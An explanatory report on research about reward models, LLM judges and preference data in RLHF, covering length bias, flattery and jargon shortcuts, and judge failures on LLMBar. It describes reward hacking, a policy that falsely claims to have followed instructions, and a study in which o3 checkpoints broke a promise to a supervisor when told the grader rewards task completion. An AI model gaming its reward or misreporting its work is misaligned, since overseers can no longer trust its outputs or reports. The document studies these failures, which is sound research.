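# Tanya Goyal's Research on Reward Models, AI Judges and Preference Data, and What It Implies for Alignment

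## Goyal's research and how training on feedback works

Tanya Goyal is a computer scientist at Cornell University who studies how to evaluate the text that language models write. Chatbot developers need such evaluation to compare finished models and also during training, when they score a model's responses and adjust the model to produce responses that score higher. Training on scores is one of the main tools of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a separate *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. This makes the chatbot's responses better only if the reward model gives higher scores to better responses.

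Papers that Goyal co-wrote between 2023 and 2025 test that link at several points. Students and colleagues led most of them. Prasann Singhal, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, led a study of reward models that favour long responses. Zhiyuan Zeng led the work on LLMBar, a test of *LLM judges* (language models that developers prompt to compare or score responses). Wenting Zhao led a study of careless and hostile voting on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models' responses.

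Goyal came to these questions from text summarization. After a degree in mathematics and computing at the Indian Institute of Technology in Guwahati and two years at Adobe Research in India, Goyal did a doctorate at UT Austin under Greg Durrett, finishing in 2023 with a thesis on fine-grained evaluation of summaries. Goyal then did a postdoc at Princeton and joined Cornell in July 2024. Goyal's website lists three current interests: reliable evaluation of large language models (LLMs), their factual accuracy, and how their behaviour depends on training data and alignment strategies. The list includes alignment only as one of the influences on behaviour. Goyal's CV lists seven invited talks from 2019 to June 2024, with titles such as "Evaluation in the GPT-3 Era", and none of the titles mentions alignment. Goyal does not seem to have given a general view of alignment in talks or interviews.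 This report therefore draws the work's implications for alignment from the papers, partly from their stated conclusions and partly by inference from their results.

### Metrics that fail where people need them

Much of Goyal's earlier work tested tools for finding mistakes in summaries, and found that they had respectable average results but did badly in the cases that mattered to anyone building a system. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that researchers commonly trained error detectors on artificial errors that did not resemble the ones real summarizers made. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2023), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, examined a popular family of metrics that generate questions about a summary and check the answers against the source. These metrics predicted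 fairly well whether a summary as a whole was accurate, but they were worse than simple exact matching of text at locating the faulty words. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, pooled nine datasets and sorted the summaries by the kind of model that wrote them. They found that much of the field's recent progress in error detection was on summaries from outdated models.

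The clearest case, and the one closest to the later work on feedback, is *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), which compared summaries of 100 articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, summarized each article from a written instruction alone. Two other systems, whose training had included summarization datasets, summarized the same articles. Three annotators per article chose among the summaries.

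The annotators overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3, but it scored about 7 points lower on the 100-point scale of ROUGE-L, the standard automatic metric. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words, in order but with gaps allowed, that a summary shares with a reference summary from the dataset. A model fine-tuned on a dataset learns to write like that dataset's references, so ROUGE-L will favour it whether or not readers do. The quality of the references was also a problem. In a later evaluation of ten LLMs, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues concluded that low-quality references had limited earlier studies and led them to underestimate human writers. ROUGE had been a tolerable proxy while all the systems being compared learned from the same references, but it failed for GPT-3, which had not learned to write like them.

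The human verdicts had a weakness too. All three annotators made the same choice on fewer than 30% of the articles. Random picks among three summaries would have agreed on about 11%, so the annotators did share a preference, but only loosely. An appendix shows little link between a summary's length and the number of votes it got, though this may not hold for chatbots, whose answers leave more room for padding than news summaries do. People who read the same article and the same summaries wanted different things. Recording a single winner per article loses that information, yet the training methods below usually start from such records.

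### From preference pairs to a trained policy

RLHF starts with a model that can already follow instructions to some degree. Developers produce this model, called the *SFT model*, by taking a language model that has learned to predict text and training it further on example responses, a process known as supervised fine-tuning. Three steps follow.

**Collecting preference pairs.** A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the better response. The label need not come from a person comparing the two responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets that label pairs in different ways. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to general questions. In a dataset from the technical forum Stack Exchange, the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model writes one response under a normal prompt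 and another under a prompt with an addition such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the response from the normal prompt is labeled as better without any comparison. All three kinds of label are called preferences, though an upvote and a paid annotator's choice are evidence of rather different things.

**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is usually itself a language model, altered so that it puts out one number in place of text. Write $R(x,y)$ for the number it gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. To connect these numbers with people's choices, researchers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

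$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $d$ is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+0.368)$, or a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every score would not change the probability, and a reward of 5 from one reward model cannot be compared with a reward of 5 from another.

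Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. In the second case, the training step moves the two scores towards the right order.

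The news study casts doubt on an assumption in Bradley and Terry's model, which places all responses to a prompt on a single scale and treats disagreement as noise. Suppose half of all readers want a brief answer and half want a thorough one. The best fit gives both answers the same score, as it would if every reader found them equally good, so a reward model fitted this way cannot distinguish the two cases.

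**Training the policy.** The chatbot in training is called the *policy*. It writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in any one update. Many small steps can still add up to a long journey, so the objective also includes a charge for total distance from the starting point:

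$$R_{\text{ppo}}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the frozen SFT model, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response is under the policy than under the SFT model. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 in their standard runs. For example, if the policy gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 100-token response 1.1 times the probability the SFT model gives it, the logarithm of the ratio for the whole response is about 9.5, and the penalty is 0.38 points of reward. The change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward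 model's score by more than that.

The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of text. Its scores have some basis in the preference data when the text resembles the SFT model's output, but they could be arbitrary on strange or repetitive text that no annotator ever compared.

### Dropping the reward model, or the human

Noam Razin's slides, *Understanding and Overcoming Pitfalls in LM Alignment*, set two routes from preference data side by side: reinforcement learning, as above, and direct preference learning, for which they cite a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues. That paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO). It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximizes the objective above gives each response its SFT probability multiplied by $\exp(R/\lambda)$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn the equation round and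 the reward appears in terms of the policy:

$$R(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. DPO puts this expression into the formula and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs. In effect, it makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the SFT model, than the dispreferred one. Developers don't need to train a separate reward model or, in the basic version, generate and score new responses during training. However, accidental differences between the preferred and dispreferred responses still affect the policy, and there is no longer a separate reward model whose scores someone might have inspected.

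With AI feedback, a language model reads the two responses and supplies the label or score that a person would have given, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. The primer *LLM-as-a-Judge / Autoraters* names Anthropic's Constitutional AI as a prominent example. AI feedback is attractive because it costs less, so a model can label far more pairs than a developer could pay people to read. But the judge's biases enter the training data through its labels. If it favors a certain style, it will do so on every pair, whereas human annotators at least disagree with one another.

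### Reward hacking

Whether or not people give the feedback, the policy trains against a proxy for what its developers want. Singhal and colleagues say that RLHF needs a reward model that matches human preferences and an optimizer that raises the reward without moving the policy too far from a sensible starting point. When these conditions fail, the policy may gain reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

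This can happen without malice or cunning. Suppose annotators tend to prefer numbered lists because, in their sample, the people who numbered their points had also thought them through. A reward model that gives credit for numbering will predict those annotators' choices quite well. During training, the policy can earn reward by numbering its points or by thinking the question through. Numbering is easier, so the policy learns it first and uses it even in answers that have nothing to enumerate. The correlation was real in the preference data, but optimization destroyed it by producing many responses that have the *surface feature* (a property such as length, tone or formatting that can vary without the response being more useful) but lack the quality that used to accompany it.

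This is also why a good score on held-out preference pairs is only weak evidence that a reward model will hold up in training. The test measures how the reward model does on responses like those in its training data, whereas training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly. The drift penalty slows this process, but it applies to any movement away from the SFT model. A better answer and one that only looks better get the same penalty if they are equally far from that model.

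### Where learned rewards are still in use

For some tasks, developers don't need a stand-in because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run tests on a piece of code. Training can then use the result as its reward. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on current post-training (everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text), distinguishes tasks that have a right answer from those that don't. Preferences are used for the second kind, such as judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder.

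Goyal's current funding is for work on learned rewards. The National Science Foundation's *Evaluation Concepts for Assessing and Improving Large Language Models* is a $300,000 grant that Goyal leads at Cornell from July 2025 to June 2028. The premise is that a response can be factual, informative and safe and still fail the user, for instance through "lack of detail in a list", and that evaluators have neglected such failings. According to the foundation's description, the project will catalogue these failings, build reward models that score responses on each, use those models to improve responses, and release the models openly. The grant abstract is evidence of what researchers think is missing, not of what AI companies do, but the decision to fund the project suggests that answer keys and unit tests had not made learned rewards obsolete by 2025.

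LLM judges are also used outside training. Besides AI feedback, *LLM-as-a-Judge / Autoraters* lists model development, ranking and the continuous monitoring of deployed systems among their common uses, so a company that trains its model on mathematics with an answer key may well use a judge to decide which of two versions is better at conversation. Sorting tasks by type also doesn't show how much of a company's training effort goes into each kind of reward. Many requests combine work that can be checked automatically with work that can't. For example, code can pass every test and come with a misleading explanation. Evidence about flawed reward models, judges and preference data has little bearing on whether the code passes, but it applies to the explanation, and to advice, summaries, tone and most of what people mean when they call an assistant helpful.

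## Response length as a shortcut in reward models

Language models tend to write longer answers after RLHF. Several teams had noticed this by 2023, and most attributed it to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues asked how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF is just extra length.

They trained Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, with PPO on WebGPT, Stack (the Stack Exchange data) and RLCD, with a separate reward model for each. The average response grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. One WebGPT question was why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model answered in a sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the model wrote a long paragraph that mentioned discomfort, safety and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

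### How much of the gain is length

The reward models gave longer responses higher scores, but better answers might simply need more words. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the scores of the SFT model and the PPO policy within each bin. They averaged the differences, weighting each bin by the number of responses in it, and called the result the *non-length reward gain*. Suppose every 100-token response scores 0 and every 200-token response scores 1, whichever model wrote it. A policy that moves from 100 tokens to 200 gains one point of reward, but its non-length gain is zero.

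Length accounted for almost all of the reward gain on WebGPT. Training raised the average reward by 0.82 points, of which only 0.02 points, or 2%, was non-length gain. Non-length gain made up 27% of the increase on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The 2% figure is less reliable because the SFT and PPO lengths on WebGPT hardly overlap, so few bins hold many responses from both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a drift penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, and the share was 15%. The figure for Stack is high because the SFT model's answers were already near the length limit, so PPO had little room to lengthen them.

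### Rewarding nothing but length

The next experiment threw the reward model away. In its place Singhal and colleagues put a formula that depends only on the number of tokens in the response:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

$L$ is the target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 100-token response scores 0.64, a 118-token response 0.76 and a 156-token response 1. The score falls again past the target, and the content of the response doesn't affect it.

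They compared the resulting policies with the SFT model using AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which chose between two responses to each of 500 prompts. They also tried a cruder baseline that drew eight responses from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate over the SFT model, with the average response length in tokens in brackets.

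| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

So a reward model fitted to tens of thousands of preference pairs did about as well as a formula that counts tokens. The WebGPT results suggest that the simulated annotators weren't judging by length alone, since the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons with 118 tokens, while the longest-of-eight responses had 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the length-only policy did better because it was penalized for drifting from the SFT model. Rambling and repetition would take it far from that model, so the easiest way to lengthen responses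 may be to write more descriptively. Consistent with this explanation, responses on WebGPT and RLCD were even longer and did worse without the penalty.

If they are right, the length-only reward did teach the policy something useful. That is a problem for anyone who relies on win rates, because a policy can beat the SFT model 58% of the time even if its reward model has learned almost nothing about good answers except that they are longer.

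### Where the bias comes from

Reward models favour longer responses much more strongly than the preference labels do. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs, which is only a mild imbalance. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward model score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The imbalance in the data can't fully explain these correlations, because WebGPT has the weakest preference for length in its labels but the strongest in its scores.

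To help explain the reliance on length, Singhal and colleagues ran each reward model through its training data five times and recorded, for every pair, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and dispreferred responses. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning the model had learned little from them. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer response higher, whether or not it was the preferred one. They interpret this to mean that most labels are hard to predict from the text, and that a small number of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, disproportionately influence what the reward model learns.

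A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate. Changing the objective to harmlessness made more difference. The scores of a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons fell with length (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO did not lengthen the responses, presumably because a short refusal is rarely harmful. The outputs eventually started to look strange, which suggests that reward models for harmlessness learn other shortcuts.

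### Which remedies worked

Four of Singhal and colleagues' remedies changed PPO or the scores it received, but not the reward model's training: strengthening the drift penalty, rescaling the rewards, penalizing length, and omitting long responses from the updates. The last two often kept the reward from rising at all. When training did work, responses were usually shorter than under ordinary PPO but still longer than the SFT model's. The best result came from rescaling rewards on WebGPT, which cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128 and still won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, as judged by simulated annotators.

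Changing the preference data had larger effects, both good and bad. *Length balancing* discards pairs until the longer response is preferred as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. On Stack, this produced responses of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and they beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it produced a reward model that agreed with the labels on only 52.6% of held-out pairs, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

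Another remedy added pairs in which the dispreferred response was a good answer to a different prompt. This cut the WebGPT correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy, but the trained policies still wrote longer responses than the SFT model on all three datasets. The Stack result is the most hopeful because it shows that a reward model can learn features other than length when the data contain them. WebGPT's labels may contain little else that a model of this size can learn.

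### What the length study leaves open

Extra length is sometimes worth having. When asked which mixture a magnet will separate, the SFT model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly picked iron nails and aluminum nails, then added a paragraph of partly muddled explanation. Non-length gain doesn't distinguish the improvement from the padding. A fuller answer counts as length, while a gain from some other surface feature, such as a confident tone, counts as non-length. The 2% for WebGPT therefore measures how closely reward followed length, not how much of RLHF's benefit was real.

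Singhal and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the win rates, which is that the simulated annotators may themselves favor length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how large that bias can be. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline, itself a version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

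Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero to estimate how the model would have done had its responses been as long as the baseline's. The range between the concise and detailed versions shrank to 41.9–51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, the rise falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can only estimate the effect of length for a model that writes some long and some short responses, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this variation.

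In an appendix, Singhal and colleagues found that DPO also lengthened responses on all three datasets, so the problem is not specific to PPO. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) examined this more closely with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In their dialogue data, the preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the dispreferred ones 75.7, yet DPO produced answers about twice as long.

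They then computed the reward implicit in the DPO policy, using the formula that expresses reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. On responses from the dataset, this reward had little or no relation to length, so a check on held-out preference pairs would not have revealed a length bias. But on responses that the trained policy wrote, length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance.

Their remedy adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the score gap inside DPO's loss, where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the preferred and dispreferred responses. When the preferred response is longer, this term supplies part of the gap, so the policy learns less from that pair than it would if the preferred response were shorter. Park and colleagues compared these policies with ordinary DPO policies kept to the same length by a strong drift penalty. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policies trained with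 the length term had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and close to 15% higher on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changed DPO in a different way and cut output length by 10–40% while improving performance.

### Other surface features, and newer reward models

Researchers found the length shortcut first, partly because length is easy to count. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite responses to contain more of it while changing as little else as possible. They then had three people, four reward models and three commercial LLM judges choose the better version. The reward models were all trained on the same popular collection of preference data.

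Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people least often on lists, because people liked lists too. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time. The LLM judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

As with length, the training data only slightly favored jargon. When only one response used jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the dispreferred response had been given more of a feature such as jargon. The models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, though it rose a little for lists and flattery. Scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, hardly changed, so that test would not have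 revealed either the bias or the fix.

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the bias toward length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each model compared a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct one. The correct answer was either normal length (171 words on average) or padded to 477. An older model from 2023 picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models picked it less often, so a short wrong answer could beat it. Padding does make a correct answer worse, but a reward model should still prefer it to a wrong one.

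Fein and colleagues found other biases in all five reward models. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user in 24–63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right. The researchers could correct for length and hedging fairly easily by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracks the feature and subtracting it. This failed for agreement with the user because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects a reward model after its training, and addresses paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as well as length.

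A fix for one feature can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against that same leaderboard-topping reward model, with a length penalty of up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. As the penalty rose, responses shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty did not raise confidence or lower accuracy. Hedges add tokens and score lower with reward models, so dropping them is an easy way to increase reward. Shorter responses may also have left the model less room to work out an answer.

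Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a fix that removes a bias from one that moves the pressure elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The outcome depends on what the policy writes after training against the corrected reward, a problem Park and colleagues had run into with DPO. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published fixes, and none came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend running a policy against the corrected reward model and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery in its responses.

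### Drifting towards reward and aiming for it

None of these results requires the policy to know that a reward model exists, since it can learn to pad its responses out of habit. A model might instead learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

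A model that pads its answers out of habit and one that pads them to seek reward behave alike as long as the grader rewards the same thing. If both came to believe that the grader now preferred brevity, the first would keep padding, whereas the second would write less.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, built their test on that difference. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents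 described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% when the grader rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training.

Those documents described an automated code grader, and the tests covered coding tasks, so the result doesn't show that chatbots trained on human preferences reason about their reward models. The Llama-7B policies in the length study were trained with PPO for at most a few hundred steps, and they seem unlikely to have learned any concept of a grader.

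The distinction matters for the remedies, though. Balancing the data or penalizing length changes which habits are rewarded, and a policy that has only habits will change accordingly. A reward-seeker would adapt just as readily and score well on the corrected reward, but its good behavior would still depend on expecting the grader to approve.

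## How AI judges reward polish and misrank similar models

One advantage of an LLM judge over a reward model is that a developer can tell it what to look for. If the judge favors long answers, the developer can tell it in the prompt to ignore length instead of collecting new preference pairs. To test whether such instructions work, researchers need pairs in which one response is plainly better, and many pairs in ordinary preference data aren't like that. In two popular datasets, AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench, human annotators agreed with one another on only 66% and 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

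In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), Zeng, Yu, Goyal and colleagues built LLMBar, a test made of 419 pairs of responses in which only one response follows the instruction. They discarded pairs where the choice was a matter of taste. In one such pair, the instruction was to write a yes-or-no question, and the responses were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The lunch question was labeled as better in AlpacaFarm.

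### Wrong answers that look better

A hundred of the pairs, the *natural* set, come from existing datasets, with edits where the instruction or label was unclear. The other 319 form the *adversarial* set, in which the wrong response tends to look better than the right one. To make the largest group of adversarial pairs, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction and searched the same dataset for a similar one with a different meaning. They used a weak model's answer to the original instruction as the right response, and an answer to the similar instruction, usually from a stronger model, as the wrong one.

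One instruction was to calculate the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The similar instruction was to explain how to calculate the surface area of a cube. The weak model answered the first with "144", which is wrong, so the researchers corrected it to "96". The competing response explains the calculation in a short paragraph ending with the formula 6s². It never mentions the number 4, and even the explanation is muddled. Still, it looks knowledgeable, and a judge that favors explanations will choose it over a bare number.

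Before checking the adversarial pairs by hand, the researchers showed each one to four judges built on ChatGPT, in both orders, and dropped it if most of the eight verdicts were right. This limits what low scores on the set can show, because the filter kept the pairs that ChatGPT tended to get wrong. ChatGPT got 32% of them right with a plain prompt. GPT-4 wasn't used in the filtering, though it may share some of ChatGPT's biases. The set also doesn't measure how often a judge errs on ordinary pairs. But the pairs do have clear answers. Two of the paper's authors who hadn't curated the data judged a sample of 60 adversarial pairs and agreed on 57, or 95%.

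### Which prompts helped

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with different prompts, averaged over both orders of the responses.

| Prompt | Adversarial set | Natural set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1% | 93.5% |
| Rules | 80.8% | 95.5% |
| Rules, with reasoning before the verdict | 76.6% | 94.5% |
| Rules and self-written criteria | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Rules and a self-written reference answer | 82.6% | 95.5% |
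| Rules, criteria and reference answer | 82.8% | 96.0% |

Under the rules, the judge must put instruction-following ahead of other qualities, such as detail. One rule is that a response should contain neither more nor less than the instruction requires. Zeng and colleagues labeled the pairs by a similar standard, so some of the improvement may come from telling GPT-4 what they meant by "better". For the self-written criteria, GPT-4 first drafts up to three questions about the task. Given a request for three health tips, for example, it asked whether the response contained exactly three. For the reference answer, it does the task itself before looking at the responses. On the cube problem, that would give it a number to compare with the 96.

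Asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often favored the more polished response even more strongly. This result is dated because developers now train models specifically to reason. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that Alibaba's small Qwen3 models judged more accurately with their thinking mode on. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reported smaller gains for larger models, which already judge well without it.

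In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 38 language models on LLMBar with the rules prompt. The best on the adversarial set was o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, with 88.6%. GPT-4o scored 84.5%, but only 70.2% with the prompt that AlpacaEval uses. That 14.3-point drop is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and the older GPT-4, which scored 79.3% with the rules prompt. These models are from 2024, but the set is still hard for small judges. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters as judges, and the models' accuracy on the adversarial set ranged from 55% to 70% depending on the training method.

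### When the judge's verdict becomes a label

Zeng and colleagues also tested two reward models from AlpacaFarm. The one trained on AI labels chose the right response in 31% of adversarial pairs, and the one trained on human labels in 38%. Both scores are below chance, so the models usually preferred the wrong response. But the ChatGPT judges used for filtering also came from AlpacaFarm, and the filter may well have selected pairs that its reward models get wrong too. The reward models' scores of 68% and 70% on the natural set are a fairer measure, though still far below GPT-4's 93.5%. Later reward models are much better. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Nvidia's Nemotron reward model got 84.6% of the adversarial pairs right. LLMBar has also become a standard part of reward model testing, since its pairs make up most of the "Chat Hard" category of RewardBench.

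A judge's wrong verdict slightly distorts a score when a developer is only comparing finished models, but with AI feedback it becomes a training label. The cube pair would enter the dataset with the paragraph marked as preferred, and DPO would make the paragraph more likely and "96" less likely. If many errors favor the same kind of answer, a reward model can learn that pattern.

GPT-4's high accuracy on the natural set is only partly reassuring. In the length study, reward models trained on mildly imbalanced labels strongly favored longer responses. A judge's bias toward polish could likewise grow in a model trained on its verdicts, even if that bias rarely decides an ordinary pair. Zeng and colleagues didn't train a policy on the judges' verdicts, so LLMBar can't show how large this effect is.

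### Rubrics as rewards

GPT-4's self-written criteria were an early version of what developers now call a *rubric*. In rubric-based training, a person or a language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, often with weights. The model being trained then writes several responses, a judge scores each one against the list, and the scores serve as rewards. Developers can use this method when no program can check the answer, as with medical advice.

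The choice of judge still matters a great deal. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small Qwen3 model on medical questions with five different judges and the same rubrics. The trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and the untrained model scored 0.257. Switching from the worst judge to the best therefore raised the score about as much as training with the worst judge did. The length shortcut also came back. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the policy's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters, up from about 4% before training. A length penalty fixed this for another of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, without lowering the score.

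A rubric can also pick out the preferred response without describing the task well. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026), a model that wrote rubrics was rewarded in training whenever a rubric led the judge to score the preferred response higher. The judge's agreement with preference labels improved, but the rubrics became less like those written by experts. Liu and Wang also trained policies against several rubric-based reward models. The policy trained against the most accurate pairwise one claimed in its responses to have followed the instructions, but it did worse than the untrained model on IFEval, a test in which a program checks requirements such as word limits.

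Liu and Wang's own reward model separates hard rules from matters of degree. The judge can run Python code to count words or check a format. The reward is the number of hard rules the response satisfies, plus a fraction below one for everything else, so good style cannot make up for a broken rule. This would resolve the cube problem if the rubric included a rule requiring a number and the judge applied it correctly.

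### Judges that share a taste

Checking whether judges from different companies agree guards against errors to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score responses by 32 models to 100 writing tasks. One response, a pitch deck for a Chinese education startup, projected rapid growth in after-school tutoring for schoolchildren. All three judges scored it above 9 out of 10, and none detected that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When Song and colleagues had the judges write down relevant background knowledge before scoring, GPT-5.1's score fell to 3.7 and Claude's to 6.5, while Gemini gave it 9.9.

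The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between their scores for individual responses averaged 0.72. Much of that agreement seems to depend on shared scoring criteria. The correlation was about 0.24 when each judge wrote its own rubric, and about 0.62 when each wrote its own criteria under the same five headings, such as "Style" and "Structure".

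Song and colleagues conclude that the judges' consensus rests largely on surface features. The pitch deck is good evidence for this, but the correlations are harder to interpret because two careful critics who look for different things will also give different scores. Without human ratings, the study can't show which scores were more accurate.

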